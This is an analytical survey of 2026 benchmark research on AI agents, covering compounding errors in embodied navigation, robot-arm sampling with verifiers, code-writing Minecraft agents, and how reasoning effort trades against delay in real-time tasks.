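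The average score on the 20 unfamiliar games rose by 2.80 points over the two revisions, from 24.54. The 95% interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or a useful gain. Scores rose in 15 of the 27 runs and fell in 12. On the five games used for feedback, the average gain was 8.42 points, which suggests that the models partly fitted their harnesses to those games.

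Some of the largest changes involved memory. One harness for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort kept reaching its decision limit and used its notes poorly. After the model changed how the harness budgeted actions, managed memory and presented observations, the harness's score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at about the same cost. In a run at xhigh effort, Sol replaced a chain of connected responses with independent calls and a short, limited memory. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99. Scores from ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. But each revision changed several things at once, so neither case isolates the effect of memory.

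The models also never kept an old version. Each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that if each run had used whichever version did best on the five feedback games, the average gain on the other 20 games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

Some of the same models do much better with harnesses that people helped design. Claude Opus 5 at xhigh effort averaged 39.95 with its own revised harnesses and 100 on the public games with Tycho, an earlier system by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague. Tycho and two comparable systems keep the complete record of play available to the model, while the harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol built for itself used isolated calls or short chains with limited notes. Tycho also makes roughly 600 to 1,060 model calls per game,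 compared with 14 to 18 for the harnesses that Opus built. Spending doesn't explain the whole gap. Retrodict, one of the systems with a complete record, scored 99.86 with GPT-5.6 Sol for about $26 per game, less than two of Sol's own first harnesses cost.

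## Carrying out low-level actions over many steps

In R2R-CE, a benchmark in which an agent follows directions through 3D scans of real buildings, the average route is nine meters long. An agent that moves 25 centimeters at a time needs 36 forward movements to cover it, plus turns. Suppose it makes each movement correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. It then completes n movements with probability

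P = pⁿ

If each movement succeeds with probability 0.99, the agent completes 100 movements 37% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.95, it does so only 0.6% of the time.

The numbers change a lot if the agent can recover. Suppose it catches and undoes a share c of its errors, then tries the movement again. Each try succeeds with probability p, ends in a caught error with probability c(1 − p), or ends the run. The chance of eventually getting past the movement is

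q = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, q is 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. An agent that catches four fifths of its errors therefore does almost as well as one that makes a fifth as many errors but catches none. It completes 100 movements about 35% of the time, but has to undo roughly four errors and repeat those movements. If it catches 90% of its errors, it completes all 100 movements 59% of the time.

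Real errors are rarely independent. If they are concentrated in a few hard tasks, pⁿ underestimates the success rate. Suppose p is 0.999 on half of the tasks and 0.98 on the other half. The average p of 0.9895 would give 35% success over 100 movements, but the agent would actually complete 90% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, an average of 52%.

Errors can also lead to more errors. A standard result in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy expert demonstrations, is that one mistake can take the policy to a state the experts never visited. It has no training for that state, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In the worst case, every later movement is wrong too. With an error rate of ε on familiar states, the expected number of wrong movements out of n is then about εn²/2 if εn is small, compared with εn if errors are independent. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100,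 that is about 5 wrong movements instead of 0.1. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) lists such shifts to unfamiliar states and compounding errors among the reasons robot policies fail.

Reasoning can raise p by improving the choice of movement, and c by helping the agent notice an error and plan how to recover. It can't make a motor turn more precisely or use feedback that the robot's body doesn't send.

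### Fourteen models with one camera

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested how well general-purpose models can steer a body through simulated buildings. They gave fourteen models two tools. The first returns one picture from a forward-facing camera. The second carries out a list of up to 50 movements. Each movement is a 25-centimeter step forward, a 15-degree turn left or right, or a final stop. On the object-search and question-answering tasks, the agent can also tilt the camera up and down. The agent gets no map, depth reading or position, and the movement tool doesn't report collisions.

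Each model attempted 100 episodes on each of six benchmarks. One person per benchmark did the same episodes through the same interface.

| Benchmark | Task | Best agent | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | Follow a route description | 83.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 94% |
| RxR-CE | Follow a more detailed description | 89% (GPT-6 Astra) | 83% |
| HM3D v1 | Find an object | 81% (GPT-6 Astra) | 85% |
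| HM3D v2 | Find an object | 91% (GPT-6 Astra) | 89% |
| MP3D | Find an object | 69% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 71% |
| HM-EQA | Answer a question about the building | 81% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 87% |

On R2R-CE, an episode counts as a success if the agent stops within three meters of the goal. The fourteen models' success rates ranged from 38% to 83%. The best published score for a system trained on navigation was 77.4%, though its developers tested it on the full benchmark. Zhou and colleagues can't rule out that some of the commercial models were trained on these benchmarks.

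The scores for finding objects are probably too low, because an agent has to stop within a meter of a marked viewpoint and the markings are incomplete. A separate copy of Opus 5.5 reviewed the model's 63 failures on the three object benchmarks and judged that the target was visible in 39 of them. In one case, the agent stopped in front of an unlabeled television.

### Where the walks went wrong

Opus 5.5 made about 34 model calls and 109 movements per R2R-CE episode. Its average success rate over three runs was 82.3%. Under the simple model, that would mean each movement was 99.8% reliable, but the failures did not look random. It failed 18 episodes in one run, and nine of those also failed in both other runs. If every episode had the same 17.7% chance of failure, about one in 200 would have failed all three times.

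The researchers used Opus 5.5 to sort the 18 failures by cause, and no person independently checked the results. In seven, the agent picked the wrong object or doorway. In five, it took roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place. In four, it wandered off while searching, and in two, the scanned building physically blocked it.

Most of these are errors of choice, and the agent could have corrected many of them. The right alternative had been in view in 14 of the 18 episodes, but the agent turned back in only three. It also chose to end every failed episode with movements left, and in 15 of its closing messages it said it could not confirm that it had arrived. In one episode, the agent reached the end of a display case, faced the doorway it should have taken, turned back to the case and stopped with 444 of its 500 movements unused. In the formula, c was low even though the agent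 often expressed doubt.

Missing feedback caused some of the other problems. The movement tool reports a step as executed even when a wall or furniture stops the agent. Blocked steps occurred in 10 of the 18 episodes. In the worst case, the agent pushed against a doorway from its 55th movement to its 192nd, repeatedly receiving the same view. More careful reasoning might have helped, since the agent could have caught the error by comparing two pictures, but a collision signal would have made it obvious.

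### Raising the reasoning effort

Zhou and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and harness on R2R-CE with the effort setting raised to max for the Claude models and xhigh for the GPT models. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Agent SDK. The GPT models ran both in Codex and in mini-swe-agent, a small open harness. The default scores for Claude are averages of three runs, and every other score comes from a single run.

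| Model and harness | Default effort | Raised effort | Change (points) | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 78% | +9.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Codex | 56% | 62% | +6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 45% | 50% | +5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3% | 56% | +4.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 74% | +3.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7% | 56% | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 52% | 50% | −2 | −0.5 |
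| GPT-5.6, mini-swe-agent | 60% | 55% | −5 | −1.3 |

The last column is based on the repeated runs at default effort. Across the fourteen models, a model's score typically varied by about 2.6 points from run to run. If scores vary equally at raised effort, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 3.0 points between a single run and an average of three, and 2.6 × √2 ≈ 3.7 points between two single runs.

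Only Fable 5's gain clearly exceeds this noise, and chance would rarely produce a gain that large even among eight changes. The average change across all eight rows is 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Without Fable 5, it is 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Extra reasoning therefore probably helped a little on these 100 episodes. These standard errors don't include variation from the choice of episodes. If the two settings had been tested on separate random sets of 100 episodes, the standard error of Fable 5's gain could have been as large as 6 points.

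With more effort, GPT-5.6's score rose in Codex but fell in mini-swe-agent. The two changes differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the evidence that the harness reversed the effect is at best suggestive. Codex used a variant of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the comparison imperfect. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's response to effort also differed between harnesses.

Opus 4.8 may have benefited from maximum effort, but eight of its episodes at that setting ran out of time and counted as failures. If it had succeeded in all eight, it would have scored 64%. In the other 92 episodes, it stopped an average of 4.45 meters from the goal, compared with 5.24 meters over all episodes at default effort. The episodes that timed out may have been harder than average, though, in which case excluding them would lower the average distance.

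Extra reasoning seems to have improved Fable 5's routes more than its decisions about where to stop. The model came within three meters of the goal at some point in 83% of episodes, up from 73.3%, and its success rate rose by almost exactly as much. At both settings, it passed the goal and stopped somewhere else in about 5% of episodes.

Newer models raised the success rate far more than any effort setting did, with less reasoning. At default effort, Opus 4.8 wrote 242 tokens per call and succeeded in 55.7% of episodes. Opus 5.5 wrote 85 tokens per call, made about half as many calls, and succeeded in 82.3%. It cost an average of $0.21 per episode, compared with $2.59 for Opus 4.8.

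### Fewer and larger movements

Another way to reduce compounding errors is to give the agent fewer decisions. Zhou and colleagues replaced the small movements with waypoints. A trained program uses a panorama with depth readings to mark up to five places the agent could walk to. The agent picks one by number, and ordinary software turns the agent and moves it there.

This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, from 5% to 43%. A model with 9 billion parameters went from 7% to 44%. Making fewer choices per route can produce a jump of this size even if each choice is no more reliable, because there are fewer chances to fail. Suppose a route takes 50 small movements or 8 waypoints, and each choice is independent. A model that completes 5% of routes using small movements gets about 94% of those movements right, but it would need to get only 90% of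 waypoints right to complete 43% of routes. The model also has more information when choosing waypoints, because the panorama shows what is beside and behind the agent, and the depth readings rule out many blocked paths.

For some models, waypoints helped much more than extra reasoning. GPT-5.5 gained 21 points from waypoints and 5 from higher reasoning effort in Codex. Opus 4.8 gained 9.3 points from waypoints and almost nothing from effort. But Fable 5 gained only 0.7 points from waypoints and 9.7 from effort. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also changed by two points or less with waypoints. These models already handled small movements well, so their remaining failures came mostly from decisions that the waypoint software leaves to the model.

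The strong models did better when waypoints were optional. Fable 5 then succeeded in 77% of episodes at 40% of its original cost, almost matching its score at maximum effort. Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 82.3% to 85.7%, and it made 41% fewer calls. Adding software that builds a map and tracks the agent's position raised its success rate to 88.0%, at about the original cost.

Taking control away from a strong model had the opposite effect. In two older navigation systems, human-written code decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer. Opus 5.5 scored only 65% and 69% in these systems. GPT-5.5, a weaker model, did slightly better in them than on its own.

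### The same agent on a real robot

In the simulator, a 15-degree turn is exactly 15 degrees. To test Fable 5 without that guarantee, Zhou and colleagues connected it to a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and kept the same camera view and movement commands. They designed 31 trials by hand at two indoor sites.

The robot completed 21 of the trials and part of another. Eight failed, and a camera fault ended the last one. The researchers warn against reading this as a success rate, since they chose the tasks and repetitions ad hoc. The pattern across tasks is more informative. The robot succeeded in all four trials that asked for a report on what it found and all four with a logical condition, such as going to a purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and to a yellow tape otherwise. It failed both counting tasks and three of six tasks with several stages. In one of these failures, it was supposed to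 turn after the second pillar but lost count as the pillars passed out of view and turned after the third.

Doorways caused a different kind of failure. The robot's body extends behind its camera, so the picture can show open space while the rear is still in the doorway. In one of two trials with the same start and instruction, the robot drove all the way through before turning and reached its target. In the other, it turned too early and its rear caught on the edge of the wall. Reasoning can help with this. When the robot got stuck at a kitchen door in another trial, the model inferred that the unseen rear was the cause and freed the robot with small turns.

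Reasoning helps much less when the robot does not move as commanded. In one trial, the model ordered a turn of about 90 degrees and the robot turned about 11. The software reported the turn the model had requested, so the model continued on a heading nearly 80 degrees off. After five meters on that heading, a robot is more than six meters from where it should be. A sensor that measures the actual turn would correct the error at once. Without one, the model has to consider that the turn may have been wrong, then infer the actual turn from the next picture.

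### Robot arms that consider several movements

Picking up and placing objects takes finer control than walking. Many robot arms use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. For each observation, the model usually produces one short sequence of movements, called a chunk, in a fraction of a second. It normally does this without reasoning or comparing alternatives.

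One way to spend more compute is to sample many candidate movements and keep the best. Kwok and colleagues measured how close the best of k candidates came to the movement that a human demonstrator had made in the same situation. The error e followed a power law:

log e ≈ log a + b · log k

For OpenVLA, an open model, 10,000 samples reduced the error by 59.3%. If the law holds over the whole range, each doubling of the samples cuts the error by about 6.5%. These figures assume a perfect selector that knows the demonstrator's movement. A working robot instead needs a verifier, a second model that estimates which candidate is best.

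RoboMonkey samples a few movements from OpenVLA, generates more by adding small random variations, and scores them with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. On four tasks with a real arm, success rose from 35% to 60%. With 40 trials per method, that gain is a little over two standard errors. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%. The gain there was 23 points for putting two groceries in a basket and zero for putting two coffee pots on a stove. An older verifier, V-GPS, lowered success on the real arm to 30%, so a poor verifier can make extra samples harmful.

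More samples may not help if all of them share a mistake. *RL²-VLA* (2026) notes that a single policy can produce many variants of the same failure, and describes a method that diversifies the candidates only when the robot appears to be failing. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, get more variety by rewording the instruction. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses the scene to write eight versions of the instruction. At every decision, the policy samples five movements for each version, and a verifier chooses among the 40.

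They tested this on three simulated tasks with deliberately awkward instructions, running each task 150 times.

| Task | Policy alone | With rewording and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a pan | 10.7% | 33.3% |
| Clearing away food | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 3.8% | 13.1% |

Partial credit on block stacking rose from 33.1% to 44.3%, but the robot still almost never finished a stack. The verifier scores how well a movement fits the instruction, so it can correct a robot that reaches for the wrong object, but it can't provide a precise placement if none of the candidate movements contains one.

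Sampling also takes time. On the graphics card used in the tests, the policy took 56 milliseconds to produce one candidate, and the full system took 453 milliseconds for 16 and 873 for 32. The verifier accounts for only about 8 milliseconds of this. RoboMonkey takes about 650 milliseconds for 16 candidates, so it can select an action about 1.5 times per second. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reduces the delay by dropping the separate verifier and choosing the candidate in which the policy is most confident.

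A policy can also reason before it moves. *MPCoT* (2026) compares two ways of doing so on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out a series of instructions. When the policy wrote a short description of the scene, the remaining subgoals and the next action, it completed five instructions in a row 88.4% of the time and took 135 milliseconds per decision. When it did the extra computation in its internal vectors, without writing text, it completed all five 89.4% of the time and took 38 milliseconds per decision, less than a third as long.

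Extra compute can also go into a larger network. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a policy with 552 billion parameters, 276 times as many as the small model it was compared with. The large model took 216 milliseconds to generate a chunk of movements, compared with 115 for the small one, although the large model ran on four high-end graphics cards.

In most of these tests, only the robot moves, so a longer delay only makes the task take longer. When targets move, a delay can cause failures. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task after a delay of 100 milliseconds.

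### Programs in place of movements

When software can carry out the movements, an agent can avoid most low-level decisions by writing a program. The computer then executes hundreds of movements exactly as written. Errors compound with each program rather than each movement, and a failed program usually returns an error message, which makes the mistake easier to catch.

In the game Minecraft, an agent that plays with a mouse and keyboard needs more than 20,000 actions to obtain diamonds. If it chose 99.99% of them correctly but could not recover from mistakes, it would get through all of them only 14% of the time. Defeating the Ender Dragon, the final opponent, takes a long chain of further steps in three separate worlds.

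Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents from Google DeepMind beat the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs using Mineflayer, an open-source library whose commands include walking to a point, digging up a block and attacking a creature. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. One program might make an agent walk to a given place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then read a text report of the result and wrote the next program.

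Code let the agents do things that a model could not do one call at a time. To find an underground fortress, one agent threw two magical objects that fly toward it, recorded each object's position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two paths crossed. A model that takes seconds per call could not have recorded positions that often. The calculated point was 43 meters from the right room, which was more than a kilometer from the agents' village.

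The agents also solved some problems once and reused the solutions. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent found a fault in the library's crafting command and told the others how to avoid it. The workaround appears in 655 later programs by all four agents. A shared workaround raises p in the formula for every program that uses it.

Even so, the run depended heavily on recovering from failures. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the agents died 605 times. A player who dies in Minecraft returns to a starting point, and its belongings stay on the ground for a few minutes, so it can recover in a way that a robot that falls down the stairs cannot. When one agent drowned with all twelve of the items needed to open the final portal, it and a teammate each sent the exact location and the deadline to a third agent, which collected everything with two and a half minutes left.

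The last fight took nearly 14 hours, and the agents spent much of that time not understanding why the dragon kept recovering. It killed them 69 times. Crystals on top of ten pillars were restoring its health, and better movement would not have won the fight while they did. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed this out and worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

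The run cost about $520 at an introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard one. The agents read about 1.35 billion tokens over roughly 24,000 model calls and wrote 16 million. Of the tokens they wrote, 4 million were reasoning, or only about 170 per call. Faldor and colleagues made a single run at one setting, so they can't say whether more reasoning would have shortened the run or how often the team would win.

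Using code also meant that the agents didn't have to interpret the screen. Mineflayer reports the exact position of nearby blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, as well as the dragon's health and current phase of behavior. It also includes a route planner. In the earlier perception model, g was close to 1. The game ran on Easy difficulty, and Gemini had already learned a great deal about it in training. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder.

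## When the world moves while the model reasons

Slow reasoning only delays a task on a desktop that waits for input, but it can make a correct decision useless when the environment keeps changing. For example, an auction may close or a ghost may reach Pac-Man before the model responds.

### Three clocks

To separate the cost of delay from the quality of decisions, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, run the same tasks under three clocks:

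- Paused clock: the environment stops while the model reasons, so reasoning takes no time.
- Wall clock: the environment keeps running, and an action takes effect after however long the model and its server actually took.
- Token clock: the environment advances by a fixed amount for each token the model writes, regardless of the server's speed.

The wall clock is closest to real use, but a model's score then depends partly on its provider's hardware and network. The token clock removes that influence. If it runs at κ tokens per simulated second, an action that took n tokens to produce takes effect after a delay of

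Δt = n/κ

Tang and colleagues set κ to 64 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which current models write, so writing 640 tokens takes 10 seconds. A new screenshot arrives every simulated second, so the agent misses nine while it writes and then sees only the latest.

The token clock is also biased, because it gives large and small models the same speed and because models divide text into tokens differently.

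### How much reasoning is worth the delay

An invented example shows why success can rise and then fall as a model reasons longer. Suppose an agent has to make a single decision, and the chance that it decides correctly after n tokens is

q(n) = 1 − 0.6e^(−n/300)

It is right 40% of the time without reasoning and almost always right after 2,000 tokens. Suppose also that the opportunity to act disappears at a random moment, after 20 seconds on average. The chance that it still exists after a delay of Δt seconds is e^(−Δt/20). At 64 tokens per second, the agent succeeds with probability

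S(n) = (1 − 0.6e^(−n/300)) · e^(−n/1280)

| Tokens | Delay | Decision is correct | Opportunity remains | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.6 s | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 345 | 5.4 s | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 640 | 10 s | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 31 s | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Success peaks at about 345 tokens. With 2,000 tokens, the agent succeeds less often than it would without reasoning, even though its decision is almost certainly correct. If the clock paused while the agent reasoned, it would succeed with probability q(n), which never falls as n grows, so a test with a paused clock would favor the highest effort setting.

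Setting the derivative of S to zero gives the best number of tokens for any writing speed κ and average opportunity of τ seconds:

n* = 300 · ln(0.6 · (1 + κτ/300))

If the model writes twice as fast, the optimum n* rises to about 523 tokens and success rises to 0.73. A faster model should therefore reason for more tokens, and it still acts sooner. At the original speed, if opportunities last less than about 3.1 seconds on average, n* falls below zero and the agent does best to act immediately.

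### Fifty tasks that don't wait

Realtime-Bench has 30 tasks on imitation websites and 20 games. In one web task, the agent must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, it steers a moving snake to five apples. Each screenshot comes with labels for the elements the agent can use, which reduces the effect of pointing errors.

Tang and colleagues tested twelve models in real time, with three runs per task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in a single run, 44%, which it reached at both low and high effort. At high effort, it completed 36% of the tasks in all three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second, with an average success rate of 27.3% at low effort.

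They also ran six of the models under all three clocks. The last two in the table are streaming models, which take in a continuous feed and are built to respond quickly. The wall-clock scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Paused, low effort | Token clock, low effort | Wall clock, low effort | Wall clock, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
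| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15.3% | 9.3% |

High effort helped all six models under the paused clock. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58%, Opus 5 from 62% to 70%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 60% to 70%. Under the token clock, Kimi K3 still improved from 24% to 36%, but Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 54% to 34%.

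At high effort, Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the environment paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% in its first run on the wall clock. Unlike the token clock, the wall clock includes time spent on network traffic and reading the prompt.

Tang and colleagues call the effect of effort on wall-clock results mixed because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 6% to 8% in its first run. Averaged over three runs, however, all six models did worse at high effort. The three other models with wall-clock tests at both settings gained slightly: 0.7 points each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 1.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

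Some of these changes are larger than chance would usually produce. A model's score typically varied by about 3 points from run to run, so the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 3 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GPT-Realtime-2 each lost more than twice that. Over the nine models, high effort lowered success by 2.8 points on average, with a standard error of 0.8. As with the navigation results, these standard errors don't include variation from the choice of tasks.

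High effort added only 0.1 to 2.2 seconds to the average decision, so these results are weak evidence about much longer reasoning. Whether the environment paused while the model reasoned affected scores far more than the effort setting did. At low effort, Opus 5's score fell 47 points when the environment no longer paused.

### Faster models still fail

Delay explains only part of the failures. Tang and colleagues varied the speed of the token clock at low effort to test the effect of time pressure. When κ doubled from 64 to 128 tokens per second, Kimi K3's score rose from 24% to 58%, close to its paused score of 60%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 54% and 60% at every speed. Even when reasoning took no time, no model completed more than 62% of tasks at low effort.

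Being fast was not enough either. GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.6 seconds per decision at low effort, half as long as GPT-6 Astra, but succeeded about a third as often. Jev 1.13, which chooses from a list of options instead of writing text, took less than half a second per decision. It succeeded on 12% of the web tasks, the only tasks it attempted.

A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, sorted 2,326 failed runs by main cause. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking coordinates even though it had information about its 10-second limit. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, but it waited one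 more second and crashed.

Other failures came from wrong clicks, misread tasks or runs that ended unfinished. These labels are a model's judgment, and the model left out another 227 failures because the evidence was unclear.

### People against agents

The results of the human comparison differ sharply between websites and games. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task with a mouse and keyboard.

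| | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |
| Games | 72.0% | 31.7% |

People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. Acting quickly helps in a game where an obstacle is approaching. The web tasks were more often difficult because they required understanding detailed, unfamiliar rules before time ran out, and the agents could read those rules much faster than people could. The human participants could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, but they had no training on the tasks, so people who knew the websites well might have done much better.

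Across all 50 tasks, the human figures average about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-6 Astra. The overall ranking depends on the mix of tasks, since people would have been far ahead if the benchmark had contained only games.

### League of Legends at three effort settings

League of Legends, a game in which players control champions with different abilities, demands more of an agent's vision and pointing. In *LOLPlay*, Yu (2026) gave agents 36 tasks in the normal version of the game, such as buying an item, reaching a certain level or destroying a tower. Each task had a different champion and a limit of 5 to 20 minutes. Most had no opposing champions, and the rest had opponents at beginner difficulty. The agents saw only screenshots and played with a mouse and keyboard. Two experienced players completed all 36 tasks between them.

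Three models attempted every task once at each of three effort settings. Partial credit is the average share of a task's requirements that the agent met.

| Model | Effort | Success rate | Partial credit | Responses per run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 25.0% | 37.7% | 43.9 | 7.5 s |
| | medium | 25.0% | 40.3% | 37.8 | 8.4 s |
| | high | 16.7% | 33.7% | 27.1 | 16.7 s |
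| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 13.9% | 32.1% | 42.8 | 8.9 s |
| | medium | 11.1% | 31.3% | 33.2 | 11.4 s |
| | high | 11.1% | 24.0% | 37.4 | 10.3 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | low | 5.6% | 22.2% | 89.8 | 2.8 s |
| | medium | 2.8% | 20.0% | 91.9 | 3.1 s |
| | high | 0.0% | 18.1% | 77.0 | 4.7 s |

Astra's drop from 25.0% to 16.7% means it completed six tasks instead of nine. By the formula in the first section, the two rates have standard errors of 7.2 and 6.2 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(7.2² + 6.2²) ≈ 9.5 points, which is larger than the 8.3-point drop.

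Astra attempted the same tasks at both settings, which can make the comparison more precise, but not enough here to establish a real effect. The strongest case for one is that Astra failed three tasks at high effort that it completed at the other setting, and gained none. Even then, if each changed outcome were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

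The results for the other two models are inconclusive. Together, the three models completed 16 of 108 tasks at low effort and 10 of 108 at high effort, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. But every model also earned less partial credit at high effort than at low effort, and the direction matches most of the Realtime-Bench results. LOLPlay is therefore weak evidence that high effort hurts performance, and no evidence that it helps.

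Yu also cautions that the experiment doesn't isolate delay as the cause. The measured delays include network traffic and retries, and GPT-6.1 Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium.

In one of Astra's runs at medium effort, the agent acted on an outdated screenshot. The screenshot showed its champion fighting a group of monsters, and the next request took 144.6 seconds. During that time, the champion killed one of the monsters and died. The agent then clicked on a point in the old fight, but in the harness's next screenshot, that point was inside an inactivity warning.

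DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the opposite problem. At low effort, it took less than half as long as Astra to respond and made twice as many responses, but it completed two tasks to Astra's nine. In a recorded comparison, it wasted turns by repeatedly clicking in the wrong places, and it spent many turns in the shop without buying the intended item. It used up its limit of 100 responses at level 1, while Astra reached level 3.

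At low and medium effort, DeepSeek reached the response limit in 55 runs. In 32 of them, it met none of the task's requirements. Across all 55 runs, it met only 5 of the 93 requirements to gain or achieve something, such as reaching a level or killing an opponent. Most of its partial credit came from requirements that an inactive player can meet, such as staying alive.

### A large delay and a small gain

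In LOLPlay, high effort roughly doubled Astra's delay. *RT-Safe* (2026), which tests navigation among hazards, includes a much longer delay. It compares eight models at three effort levels on 36 hard real-time tasks. Raising effort above medium increased the delay and worsened the safety score for every model.

Anthropic's Fable progressed slightly farther along the route with each decision, 1.88 meters instead of 1.69, but its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Counting only response time, its progress fell from about 29 centimeters per second to less than 4. The surroundings also had nine times as long to change before each action, so a better choice could still end in a collision.

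### Why a real-time score can be higher

Comparing a paused score with a real-time one can also mislead in the other direction. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two open Qwen models on 170 tasks from 34 browser games, first with the game paused during reasoning and then without pauses. Each model played either with a mouse and keyboard or by choosing named actions such as "jump".

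| Model and controls | Paused success | Real-time success | Real-time seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, mouse and keyboard | 12.7% | 15.6% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named actions | 12.5% | 15.6% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, mouse and keyboard | 13.8% | 17.1% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, named actions | 13.6% | 16.8% | 6.4 |

All four combinations did about 3 points better when the game kept running. The paused figures are averages of ten complete runs, which varied by only about a point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

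Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two conditions directly, because the agent gets a fixed number of actions, 100 per task, instead of a fixed amount of time. In the paused version, an action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions give 20 to 50 seconds of play. At 6.2 seconds per step, they take more than ten minutes of game time. If the agent loses, the harness restarts the game and keeps the agent's best progress, so a slow agent can benefit from the game continuing while it reasons.

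Realtime-Bench avoids this problem by ending runs after a set time in the environment, such as five minutes. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) instead pairs each of 100 real-time minigames with a version that isn't real-time. Its harness also controls the clock, so researchers can vary how long an agent has to respond to the same task.

### Fast and slow reasoning in parallel

An agent can react quickly and still plan carefully if two models run at once. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in three text-based games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic; in Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear; and in Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. The games measure time in tokens, advancing one step for every 4,000 to 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default one,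 such as continuing in the same direction.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent:

- A reactive agent, based on DeepSeek V3, chooses a new action at every step and writes little before it does.
- A planning agent, based on DeepSeek R1, reasons at length and then carries out a sequence of actions, even if the game has moved on since it started.
- AgileThinker runs both models. The planner reasons continuously, and near the end of each step the reactive model reads the latest state, along with whatever the planner has written so far, and picks an action.

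The reactive model in AgileThinker doesn't have to wait for a finished plan. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent running alone went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. The planner had found that this apple led to a dead end, but it was still reasoning about a position two steps old. In AgileThinker, the reactive model read the planner's warning in time and turned toward a safer apple.

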